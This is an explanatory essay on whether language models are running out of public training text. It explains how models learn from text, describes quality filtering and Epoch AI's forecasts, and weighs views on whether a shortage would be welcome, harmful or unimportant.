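# What running out of training text would mean for language models

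## How a language model learns from text, and what running out means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train a model by giving it trillions of words, until recently nearly all written by people, and adjusting it to improve its predictions. They don't write the rules of English or the facts of geography into it. The collections of text they use have grown far faster than people produce new text. In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, warned that the supply of usable public text could run out within years. Wendy Grossman's column *Lost for words* (2022) ended by suggesting that this might not be a bad thing. Whether it would be depends on what a model learns from all that text and what it would fail to learn without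 more.

### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. Common words are usually one token, while rare words are split into several. *The difference between tokens and words* gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four. An English token averages about 0.8 of a word according to Epoch AI's study *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), and about three-quarters of a word according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The difference is too small to matter for questions about the supply of text.

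The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". The model outputs a list of probabilities for the next word: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your", 0.08 for "that". (A real list covers every token in the model's vocabulary.) To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and makes a new list for the longer text. A chatbot produces its answer by repeating these steps.

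In training, the next token is already there on the page, so developers can score the prediction against it. The score is the loss. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) give the usual definition: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the word that really came next. Take a model that gave the right word a probability of 0.25. Its loss on that word is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it would be zero. Each doubling of the probability takes off the same 0.69. One can also think of a guessing game: a loss of 1.39 is the score of a guesser who has narrowed the choice to four equally likely words, and 0.69 that of a guesser who is down to two. Over a whole text of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, the loss is the average:

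$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly shifts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them) in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The model learns by repeating this step over trillions of tokens. The loss never reaches zero, because what people write is not entirely predictable. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained small models on only 200 million tokens and estimated that one of their recipes could not bring the loss below 3.43, however large the model. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3 per cent.

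Predicting the next word teaches a model more than phrasing, because a good guess often takes knowledge. Finishing the sentence "The square root of 4 is" takes a little arithmetic, and finishing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" takes a fact about literature. Jurafsky and Martin, who give both examples, add that a model trained on many sentences in which the professor is a "he" may pick up that unwelcome association too.

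The loss does not measure truth, though. When a web page states something false, a model lowers its loss on that page by predicting the falsehood. Facts also tend to take up very few tokens. In "The Moon turns once on its axis every 27 days", one word gives the number and the other nine are mostly a matter of wording. If a model's probability for "27" rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the average loss over ten tokens falls by only 0.07, and predicting the phrasing slightly better could lower it just as much. A lower loss can come from better wording or better knowledge, usually some of both, and we cannot separate the two from the loss alone.

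### The stages of training

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and largest stage. A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, because a question on the web may be followed by an answer, another question or an advertisement. Post-training turns the model into something people can use. Developers first continue the same next-token training on examples of instructions with good responses. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers or actions and those that earn a high reward become more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct.

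*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the making of six open models in unusual detail. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion more in a "mid-training" stage with the same objective, better-chosen text and longer documents. Later fine-tuning on examples used about 330 billion tokens, some 2 per cent of the pretraining figure. For reinforcement learning, the team had copies of the model work with tools such as a search engine, or with a simulated user, and a program scored the results. The team credits pretraining with most of the model's knowledge and its general command of language. A shortage of text would therefore mainly affect pretraining, while reinforcement learning is limited by the supply of tasks and ways to score them. The pretraining material also includes about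 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, meaning text that models wrote or rewrote, so it is no longer accurate to assume that language models learn only from human writing.

### Fluency, human-likeness, accuracy and substance

Saying that a model "writes well" can mean several things. Fluency is grammatical, coherent and natural wording, whether or not the content is true. Human-like quality is how hard it is to tell the model's text or conversation from a person's. Factual accuracy is whether the statements are true. Substance is content that is true, relevant to the question and specific enough to use.

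Suppose someone asks why we always see the same side of the Moon, and gets one of these (invented) answers:

- "The Moon always shows us the same face because, unlike the Earth, it does not rotate. With no spin of its own, it simply glides around us with one side turned our way."
- "The Moon's constant face is a fascinating result of its long relationship with the Earth. Many forces have shaped that relationship over time, and together they give us the view we know today."
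- "Moon is turning also, but one turn take same time like one trip around Earth, 27 days about. So is always same side to us. Earth gravity made it slow down to this, long ago."

The answer about a Moon without spin is fluent but false, because a Moon that did not rotate would show us all its sides over a month. A falsehood that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. The answer about a fascinating relationship is just as fluent and contains no clear error, but a reader learns nothing from it. Both answers are empty text, which reads well but lacks substance because it is false, unsupported or vague. The clumsy answer describes the mechanism correctly and gives a number that anyone can check.

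An accurate answer can still lack substance. "The Moon orbits the Earth" is accurate but does not answer the question. Whether an answer seems human is separate from its other qualities. Many readers would probably guess that a person typed the clumsy answer, because its mistakes are those of somebody writing in a second language. A program with hardly any knowledge can also lead people to respond to it as they would to a person. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966 and that imitated a psychotherapist. People held intimate conversations with it, and some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed.

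More training text might greatly improve one of these qualities and barely improve another. Any argument that less new text would lead to less convincing nonsense therefore needs evidence about each quality separately.

### What counts as high-quality text

Developers filter the text they collect before training on it, because much of the web is boilerplate, stray code, pornography or abuse. By "high-quality" text they generally mean books, news articles, scientific papers and Wikipedia, while "low-quality" text includes social media posts, blog posts and comments. But *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) says that "high-quality" has no good definition for pretraining data. For their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues count one dataset as higher quality than another of similar size if training on it gives a better model, a practical test that they call fairly vague. They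 expect books to beat YouTube comments on this test.

Nobody can grade billions of pages by hand, so developers use a small program to sort them. They usually pick a set of texts they regard as good and train a classifier to tell these from ordinary web pages. They then score every page with the classifier and keep the top fraction. Their choice of good texts strongly affects which pages they keep.

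Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for its 2020 model GPT-3, using Wikipedia, books and popular web articles as examples of good text. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from bigger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. The separate effects were modest (a doubling of local house prices was associated with a score one percentage point higher), and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only about 14 per cent of the variation between schools. In a comparison that matters more for the value of fluent text, they found no significant difference between the scores of thousands of articles from factually reliable news outlets and thousands from unreliable ones. Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored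 lower than fan fiction.

That filter worked from simple word patterns. Some of its successors copy the judgements of a large language model that has graded pages for educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three of these on 100,000 web pages. They had a model rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same, and scored both versions. On a scale of 0 to 5, the average score from the best-known filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the filter, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the pages that had scored too low now passed. The rewriting was automatic, so some pages surely changed in more than style, and the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Still, scores from the best-known filter rose in all 26 subject areas checked.

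Filtering still helps, though it does more to remove poor pages than to find good ones. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained small models on increasingly selective slices of the web. The models' scores on school-level science questions generally rose, but their predictions of the "good" texts themselves often got worse, which should not happen if the filter were finding pages that resemble those texts. The classifier scores a page by how likely it would be among the good texts relative to how likely it would be on the ordinary web, so a page can score well mainly by being unlike most of the web. One of the good sets draws on posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, so a social media post can count as high quality, and the type of source is only a rough guide to quality.

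A stricter filter leaves less text but may still produce a better model. In experiments with German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared training for several passes (complete readings of the text) on a small, strictly filtered set with training for one pass on a larger, more loosely filtered set. The small set gave better results at every model size and budget tried. Its text was selected for coherence, density of facts and clarity of teaching, which are closer to measures of substance than likeness to Wikipedia is.

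The line between good and bad text is therefore partly a choice, and that choice affects how much text counts as good. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 to 40 per cent of web text is usable after duplicates are removed.

### What "running out" means

Developers can run out of new text comparable to what they have already used, but they can keep reusing the text they have. A developer who has trained a model on all of Wikipedia, for example, can train the next model on it too. In the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, new text runs out when the largest training sets become about as large as the whole stock of usable public text that people have written.

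Training sets grow because computing power grows. As computing power increases, developers get the best results by enlarging the model and the training text together. As a rule of thumb, the text should grow with the square root of the computation, so four times the computation needs twice the text. Kim and colleagues estimate that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year and web text grows 3 per cent a year. Villalobos and colleagues found that the training sets of some 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 grew about 2.4-fold a year. They assume that the web grows by between 0 and 10 per cent a year.

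A training set that grows by a factor of 2.4 each year doubles in under ten months, while the web, growing at 3 per cent a year, takes 23 years to double. At these rates, a training set only a hundredth the size of the stock of text would catch up with it in about five and a half years. Even a large error in the estimate of the stock would move the date when text runs out by a few years at most, provided the trend holds. It may not hold, because electricity, chips and money all limit computation, and if computation grew more slowly, so would the demand for text.

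Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. That is the same order of magnitude as the text in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most open training sets come. The wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Past that point, a developer with more computing power can still build a larger model or train for longer on the same text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), when natural language is the limit, extra computation "buys only repeated passes over the same tokens". Each further pass eventually adds less than the one before. Developers can also look for material other than public human text, and Villalobos and colleagues think they will probably find enough for progress to continue.

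## Three views of what a shortage would do

Wendy Grossman, writing within weeks of ChatGPT's release, thought that training models on so much text was producing empty talk in better prose, and she saw some benefit in running out. Other observers credit ever larger collections of text with most of AI's recent progress and would be sorry to see that progress slow. Others expect little to change, because developers have other material to train on and other ways to improve a model.

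### A shortage would be welcome

Grossman saved her case for the last sentence of *Lost for words*. If running out of text means "a halt on improving the human-like quality of language generators' empty phrases", she wrote, that may not be so bad. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. A shortage of text would halt gains in the human-like quality of what models write.
2. Those gains make people readier to believe text that has no meaning behind it.
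3. The halt would cost nobody anything of equal worth.
4. So the halt would be no bad thing.

She supports some of her premises better than others. She presents the halt only as a possibility, based on Epoch AI's 2022 forecast that high-quality text could run out by 2026. She never states the premise about worth, but the word "empty" implies it, since making text more human-like is of little benefit if the text has no content. She relies on other writers for the claim that human-like wording makes people believe nonsense, so her argument depends on theirs being sound.

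Most of that support comes from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In her lecture slides *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) separates the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which she defines as the relation between that form and something outside language. A model trained on text gets only the form. Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no system can learn meaning from form alone, and they illustrated this with a story about an octopus.

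Two people, A and B, send each other messages. An octopus, O, listens in and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, but it has never seen any of the things they write about. Then O takes B's place. When A admires the sunset, O can answer that the sunset reminds it of lava lamps. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, O can reply, "Cool idea! Great job!" But then A writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only a stick, and asks what to do. Bender took O's answers to this message from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. They included "The bear is chasing me!" and "You're not going to get away with this!" Bender argues that O's earlier replies had seemed to make sense only because A, a person, could make sense of them.

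Chatbots now give usable advice about bears, so that example is dated, but Bender's claim is about what text can teach, and her newer example doesn't depend on any particular model. She asks whether you could learn Thai if you lived in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time, no one to talk to, and no books containing pictures or words in another language. You might notice which strings of letters recur, or look for the translation of a novel you know well. Bender thinks only tricks like the second one work, because they bring in knowledge from outside the Thai text.

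If she is right, a shortage of text would limit only how well models imitate language, because more text cannot add meaning that was never in the text.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), meaning that it stitches together pieces of language according to probability, without reference to what they mean. They argue that people can't help reading meaning into fluent text. In Bender's summary, most of the harms come from this habit combined with the models' "ersatz fluency". For example, when a machine translation reads smoothly, readers assume it is accurate and blame the original writer for the program's mistakes.

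Other harms require someone who intends to deceive. *Stochastic Parrots*, an article in the radical science magazine Science for the People, describes how one person could flood a public debate with coherent-looking text and make it appear that many people cared about the subject. Grossman cites a prediction that Renée DiResta, a researcher of online propaganda, made in The Atlantic in 2020 that generated text would make the supply of disinformation infinite. Fluency matters because fake letters from the public are of little use to a propagandist if they don't read as though the public wrote them.

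A chatbot can also mislead people when nobody intends to deceive them. In *All-knowing machines are a fantasy*, an essay published in the same month as Grossman's column, Emily Bender and Chirag Shah, who studies search engines, warn of ChatGPT's "seductive fluency" and call such systems unsuitable as sources of knowledge. Bender told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that an all-knowing computer is "not what we can provide and not what we need". She and Shah have two objections. The first is that developers built the models to produce plausible sequences of words, so a search engine made from one will make things up. Bender goes further in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, saying that when such a system gives a correct answer, "this is just by chance". The second objection would apply even to a chatbot that was usually right. People learn about a subject by comparing sources and refining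 their questions, and they miss the chance to do so when a chatbot gives them a finished answer.

Bender adds that a chatbot is arguably more dangerous when it is right 95 per cent of the time than when it is right 70 per cent of the time. An invented example shows how this could be true. Suppose a reader asks 100 questions. If the chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time, she gets 30 wrong answers, but she soon learns to check everything and catches nine errors in ten, so she believes three falsehoods. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, she gets only five wrong answers, but she has stopped checking and believes all five. If she still checked enough to catch half of those errors, she would believe slightly fewer falsehoods than with the less accurate chatbot.

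In his 2023 essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gives a reason why such errors are hard to notice. A photocopier at a German construction company copied the plan of a house with three rooms of different sizes, and the copy labelled all three as 14.13 square metres. To save memory, the machine had stored one image for several labels that looked alike and printed it in each place. Readers would have noticed a smudged number, but these numbers were crisp and wrong. Chiang compares a language model to a compressed copy of the web that has kept the gist and lost much of the detail. The model fills the gaps with something plausible, and because its sentences are grammatical, nothing looks blurred. He also asks what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original, which is close to Grossman's unstated premise about worth.

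*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, makes the point more bluntly. It takes its key term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while Frankfurt's bullshitter cares only about making an impression, like an orator who praises the founding fathers so that the crowd will think him a patriot. The paper argues that developers design chatbots to produce text that passes for a person's, and that this aim does not include truth. It therefore objects to the word "hallucination", which suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally slips, when the same process produces both its true and its false sentences. The paper distinguishes "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard"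 bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. Its main claim needs only the soft kind, so it does not have to show that a program has intentions.

Bender accepts that synthetic text has proper uses, where only the wording matters or where someone can check the content quickly and thoroughly. Her examples include a practice partner for language learners, characters in games, help with short pieces such as emails, and finding the name of a thing one can only describe. She asks whether these uses justify the environmental and social harm. The slides cite 2019 estimates that one procedure for training a model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year, and that raising a standard score for English–German translation by 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in extra computing. The uses she lists are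 real but modest; today's models already serve most of them, and a halt in further gains would take none of them away.

There might even be a benefit. Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommended that developers curate and document their datasets instead of taking in everything on the web, and that researchers explore directions other than ever larger models. Few developers had much reason to follow this advice while new text was free and plentiful. A shortage would give them one. Grossman saw some good in it too, since a wider notion of acceptable text, or a search for new sources, could make the training material more diverse. (People who want AI development slowed for reasons of safety may welcome a shortage without caring about prose at all.)

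### A shortage would be a loss

Ross Andersen discussed the same forecast in The Atlantic a month after Grossman and drew a gloomier conclusion. In the extract printed in beSpacific's *What Happens When AI Has Read Everything?*, he ranks good prose "among the most difficult things to produce in the known universe". He says models trained on books write much better than models trained on large numbers of social media posts, so a developer who runs out of books can't simply substitute other text. Without new text, AI's "hot streak" might end early.

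*When we calculate how many well-constructed sentences remain for AI to ingest* (Althouse, 2023), a blog post of the same week, quotes Andersen on what running out would look like. He estimates that ten trillion words would cover all digitized books and scientific papers and much of the world's blogs. A future system could absorb the whole written record in its first few months. After that, he jokes, it would need only "a two-hour reading vacation each January" to read the previous year's books and papers. At that point, developers could no longer improve models by training each one on much more text than the last.

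Tamay Besiroglu, a forecaster at Epoch AI, saw "a serious bottleneck" when the Associated Press interviewed him about the institute's updated study (O'Brien, 2024, *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’*). He said that developers who run into a limit on text can no longer scale up their models efficiently, and that scaling up has probably been the most important way of expanding what models can do and improving the quality of what they write. He thought the field might struggle to keep up its pace, but did not say that progress would stop.

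Besiroglu and Grossman could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether it is bad news, because he speaks of capabilities and she speaks of phrases. Someone who thinks that training on more text makes a model better at medicine, programming and translation, as well as at sounding human, would expect a halt to prevent further improvement in those skills, a loss that the word "empty" does not describe.

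The most recent account of what a shortage would put at risk comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which Stanford University convenes a panel of experts every five years. Its third report appeared in November 2026. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years to scaling, or building systems with ever more computing power and data. The panel says AI is already transforming software development, mathematics and the creative industries, and speeding up science, as the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry recognized. Some of this progress did not come from training on more prose. Half of the chemistry prize went to the makers of a program that learned from biological data to predict the shapes of proteins. But language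 models now do programming and mathematics, and that work is hard to dismiss as mere fluency with words.

The panel also finds that scaling is in trouble, because new, high-quality data is running short and computing for the most advanced models costs too much, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel therefore doesn't treat text as the only limit, and it expects progress to continue through smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. "Time to reason" means computation that a model uses to write out intermediate steps before it gives a result, which lets developers improve its answers without more training text. AI100 therefore agrees with Besiroglu about the cause of past gains but is more hopeful about what comes next. Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter* is gloomier, and says that AI's apparently exponential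 growth may be nearing a "structural ceiling" set by a lack of data.

Companies' efforts to escape a shortage could also do harm. O'Brien notes that they would come under pressure to use emails, text messages and other material that people now regard as private. In the same report, Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hoped that people would still have reasons to contribute as cheap, automatically generated "garbage content" spread across the internet, and said AI companies should worry about that too. Readers who share Grossman's dislike of empty text might welcome a shortage, but it could bring more of that text into the training sets.

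### A shortage would hardly matter

The forecasters who warned of a shortage still expected progress to continue, and in 2022 they considered three ways to make the text last longer: accept text of lower quality, find new sources, or train in ways that need less data. *Lost for words* compares these to fracking, renewable energy and energy efficiency, and Grossman guesses that developers, like the energy industry, may need all three. She doubted one new source, text written by models, and asked, "Is there anything real in there?"

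The confident version of this view is that the supposed shortage concerns only one kind of data. *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, from the nonprofit OpenMined, responds to Elon Musk's claim that AI training had exhausted all human data and to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's talk of "peak data". OpenMined accepts that the easily collected data on the public web has been used up, but estimates that developers have trained, tested and used AI on less than 0.01 per cent of the world's data. The rest comes to more than 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes) and doubles every two years. Much of what would be useful is held by hospitals, laboratories and companies.

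That estimate needs care because most data is not prose. Grossman opened her column with the same mass of purchase records, location logs and sensor readings, and pointed out that none of it helps a model write like a person. OpenMined also has an interest in the answer because it builds networks for sharing private data. But its argument doesn't depend on the 99.99 per cent. It also reports that people send ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts each day. If a prompt averaged only 20 tokens, which is a guess, a year of prompts would contain about 18 trillion tokens, more than the 15.1 trillion on which the K2 Team pretrained its largest model. Many prompts must be repetitive or private, and they are not equivalent to textbooks as training text, but the quantity is not trivial and people write a new supply every year.

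OpenMined also points out that a model no longer has to learn everything in training. In a method called retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for documents relevant to the user's question and gives the model passages from them to use in its answer. The model can then draw on a newspaper article published that morning without having been trained on it. Retrieval supplies facts but does little to improve the model's prose, so it addresses the worry that models write fluently but say false things.

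Others question whether models need to keep growing. Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, told O'Brien that "we don't necessarily need to train larger and larger models", since developers can also get more skilled systems by specializing a model for a particular task. But he said that training models on the output of models is like photocopying a photocopy, with some information lost each time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that his company had experimented with generating lots of synthetic text, and argued that the quality of text matters more than whether a person or a model wrote it. He also had reservations, saying there would be "something very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in.

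Children are the most suggestive evidence that text need not be the limit. In a passage Althouse quotes, Andersen observes that his 13-year-old son has taken in orders of magnitude fewer words than ChatGPT, yet understands what he reads with more subtlety. Andersen says that if his son's mind runs on algorithms, they are better than ChatGPT's. If so, researchers who found better algorithms could do much more with the text they already have. Bender draws a different lesson from small children, who learn a language with someone paying attention to the same thing at the same time, and not from television or radio alone. If the lack of such contact with people and things is what limits models, learning more efficiently from text won't fix it.

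### Where the views part

Grossman, Andersen and Besiroglu all assume that a shortage would hold models back, but they disagree about whether anything valuable would be lost as a result. OpenMined and Papernot doubt that it would hold models back much. Whether it would depends on which limit models reach first. AI100 cites the cost of computing alongside the shortage of data, and if money, chips or electricity run out before text does, a shortage of text will make little difference, good or bad.

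If a shortage of text does limit progress, the size of the loss matters. Grossman describes a halt, while Besiroglu describes a slowdown. Researchers can measure how much a developer can still gain from old text.

Which abilities suffer matters even more. Grossman's hope depends on human-like quality being among them. Suppose instead that models learned to write fluently long ago, and that they now gain mainly rare facts and unusual skills from each further trillion tokens. A shortage would then leave their prose fluent but limit the knowledge that might have given it substance, which is nearly the opposite of what she hoped for. Substitutes for human text also affect different abilities. Model-written text might maintain fluency without adding new facts about the world, while retrieval adds facts but doesn't affect fluency. The prediction that developers will find a substitute is therefore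 incomplete until we know which abilities it would support.

The remaining disagreement is about whether fluency misleads. That depends on whether models grow more truthful as they grow more fluent, and on whether readers take good prose as a sign of good content and check less as errors become rarer. Bender's comparison of 95 per cent with 70 depends on both, since the harm comes from the remaining errors that nobody catches.

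## Is usable text running out, and is it the limit that binds?

Epoch AI's central forecast is that developers will have used all the usable public text by 2028. The institute has already moved that date once, by about four years. Developers who run short of chips or money may take longer to use all the text.

### How Epoch AI estimates the stock

Villalobos and colleagues start by estimating that the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines can find, has about 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their central estimate is a little higher, at 510 trillion, because they work with ranges rather than single numbers.

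Keeping only the usable 10 to 40 per cent leaves between about 50 and 200 trillion tokens. To allow for repeated passes, they then count the stock as two to five times larger than it is. With values from the middle of both ranges, the sum is

$$510 \text{ trillion} \times 0.2 \times 3 \approx 300 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The 2024 version of the study puts the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens. The lowest input values give about 100 trillion and the highest about 1,000 trillion, which match the ends of the published 90 per cent interval. Only about a third of the 300 trillion is distinct text, and the rest counts repeated readings of the same text.

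Villalobos and colleagues estimate when developers will fully use the stock by combining two forecasts, one that extends the past growth of training sets and one based on computing power. They give an 80 per cent chance that it will happen between 2026 and 2032.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold about as many. Adding all this private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. The researchers doubt that developers could use most of it anyway, because doing so would gravely violate people's privacy, much of the writing is poor, and it is split among rival companies.

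The date also depends on how developers divide their computation between the size of the model and the amount of text. The computation for a training run, $C$, is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, $N$, times the number of tokens, $D$. For a conventional model, the best result for a given amount of computation comes at about 20 tokens per parameter. But a company pays to run its model every time a customer uses it, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Many companies therefore overtrain, meaning that they train a smaller model on more text than is best for the computation spent. If a developer raises the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor $k$ and keeps the computation fixed, then

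$$C \propto N D, \quad \frac{D}{N} = 20k \quad \Rightarrow \quad D \propto \sqrt{kC}$$

Overtraining by a factor of 5 takes 2.2 times the text, and by a factor of 100, ten times. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers would fully use the stock by 2027 if they overtrain by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if they overtrain by a factor of 100. Under their simple model of costs and revenues, even a factor of 100 might be profitable.

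No disclosed training run comes close to the 2025 scenario. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model about tenfold. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that uses 35 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, or about 860 per active parameter. Microsoft AI estimates that the best ratio for models of this design is about 100 to 200, so it overtrained by a factor of roughly four to nine. If that much overtraining is typical, the 2027 scenario is more relevant.

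### Why the 2022 forecast moved

Under Epoch AI's first forecast, high-quality text would run out "before 2026" according to one of its pages and "by 2024" according to another. Both dates have a basis in the original paper. Its central estimate was mid-2024 if training sets kept growing as they had, with a 90 per cent interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. Its forecast based on computing power gave early 2024. The abstract's "before 2026" is roughly the late end of those ranges.

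In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of good text by counting books, papers and code. They put scientific papers at up to 170 million, or about a trillion words at 6,000 words each, and digitized books at 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words. Such sources made up 30 to 50 per cent of training sets at the time, and the team assumed that future sets would keep that proportion. This gave a total of about 9 trillion words, or about 10 trillion tokens.

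That method tied the amount of usable web text to the supply of books and papers. It assumed that a good training set had to be up to half books, papers and code, so a developer who ran out of those could not make up the difference with web pages. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than curated collections. Villalobos and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption and raised their estimate of good text about fivefold. Other experiments showed that models can read the same text several times without much harm, which added the further factor of two to five.

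The two changes account for most of the increase from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens. This thirtyfold increase moved the date by only about four years, because training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year.

The first forecast came true in the sense that developers have since trained models on more text than the entire high-quality stock Epoch AI counted in 2022. According to the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, which collects figures from developers' reports, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens in July 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion that September. They passed the limit by using text that the count had left out. The same could happen to the 2024 estimate, although filtered web text was an unusually large omission, and it's hard to name another source of public writing on that scale.

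### What developers have disclosed

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports the "peak data" claim and Epoch AI's range of 2026 to 2032 in a section called "Will Models Run Out of Data?", but gives no new count. It finds no definitive evidence that model-written text can fully make up for a shortage in pretraining, and describes cleaning and selecting the text developers already have as more promising.

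Stanford HAI's main example is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. It calls the two models' results comparable on several tests, including a mathematics competition for American high-school students. That overstates the similarity, since its own chart gives OLMo 3 a score of 78.1 per cent and Grok 4 a score of 92.7. Post-training also greatly affects performance in competition mathematics, so the example is weak evidence of how much text pretraining needs.

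According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of the training sets for several of their largest models. Most of the disclosed figures come from developers who release their models for download, and the biggest training sets may well be secret.

Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, has the largest disclosed figure. It was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, including public posts from Instagram and Facebook, according to Meta documentation quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. That total includes images and video as well as text. Meta describes the Llama 4 data mixture as "more than 30 trillion tokens", so Scout may have been trained on some of it more than once.

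The largest training sets disclosed in 2026 are a little smaller. The Chinese delivery company Meituan trained its model on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to *LongCat-2.0*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for the V4 models, and Microsoft AI used 30 trillion, all from human-made sources. Others used much less. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), by the online retailer JD.com, reports 20 trillion, and *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team, reports 15.5 trillion.

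These counts are less exact than they look. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) fits more text into each token than the others in the comparison, any of which would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. About 70 per cent of the text came from a collection that the chip maker Nvidia had published, so some developers are training on much the same text. Developers' totals also often don't separate new text from repeats, whereas Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* counts each piece of text once, however often a model reads it.

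Given those cautions, this projection is rough. If the largest training set doubled every year from Scout's 40 trillion tokens in April 2025, it would reach 80 trillion in April 2026, 160 trillion in April 2027 and 320 trillion in April 2028. It would pass Epoch AI's 300 trillion about a month before that last date.

The disclosed sets are behind that schedule, and none from 2026 is near 80 trillion tokens. Excluding Scout, which includes images and video, the largest disclosed set grew from 18 trillion tokens in 2024 to 35 trillion in 2026, doubling in about two years. At that pace, developers would run out of distinct text, at about 100 trillion tokens, in 2029. By repeating text, they would reach 300 trillion in late 2032, at the very end of Epoch AI's range. A company that publishes nothing could reach either point much earlier.

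### What shrinks the usable stock

Many site owners now ask AI companies not to collect their public pages, usually through a small file that lists what a crawler (a program that collects pages) may visit. The file doesn't block crawlers, but a developer who respects it loses the text. Stanford HAI reports that the amount of openly available training data continues to decline and that companies are turning to private sources. Licensing deals keep good text in use, but only for developers who can pay. In May 2025, for example, the New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon for training.

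Copyright may have a similar effect. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned, but not keep a library of pirated copies. If other courts follow that reasoning, the law will raise the cost of books more than it reduces the number available. If a court instead required permission for training itself, far fewer books would be available.

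The company Graphite found that AI has generated just over half of newly published online content since early 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Such counts depend on software that classifies pages as human or AI-written, and it can misclassify them. They also cover only new pages, while most of the stock of text that Epoch AI counted in 2024 is older. The more immediate effect is that the supply of new human text grows more slowly than the web if half of each year's new pages come from models.

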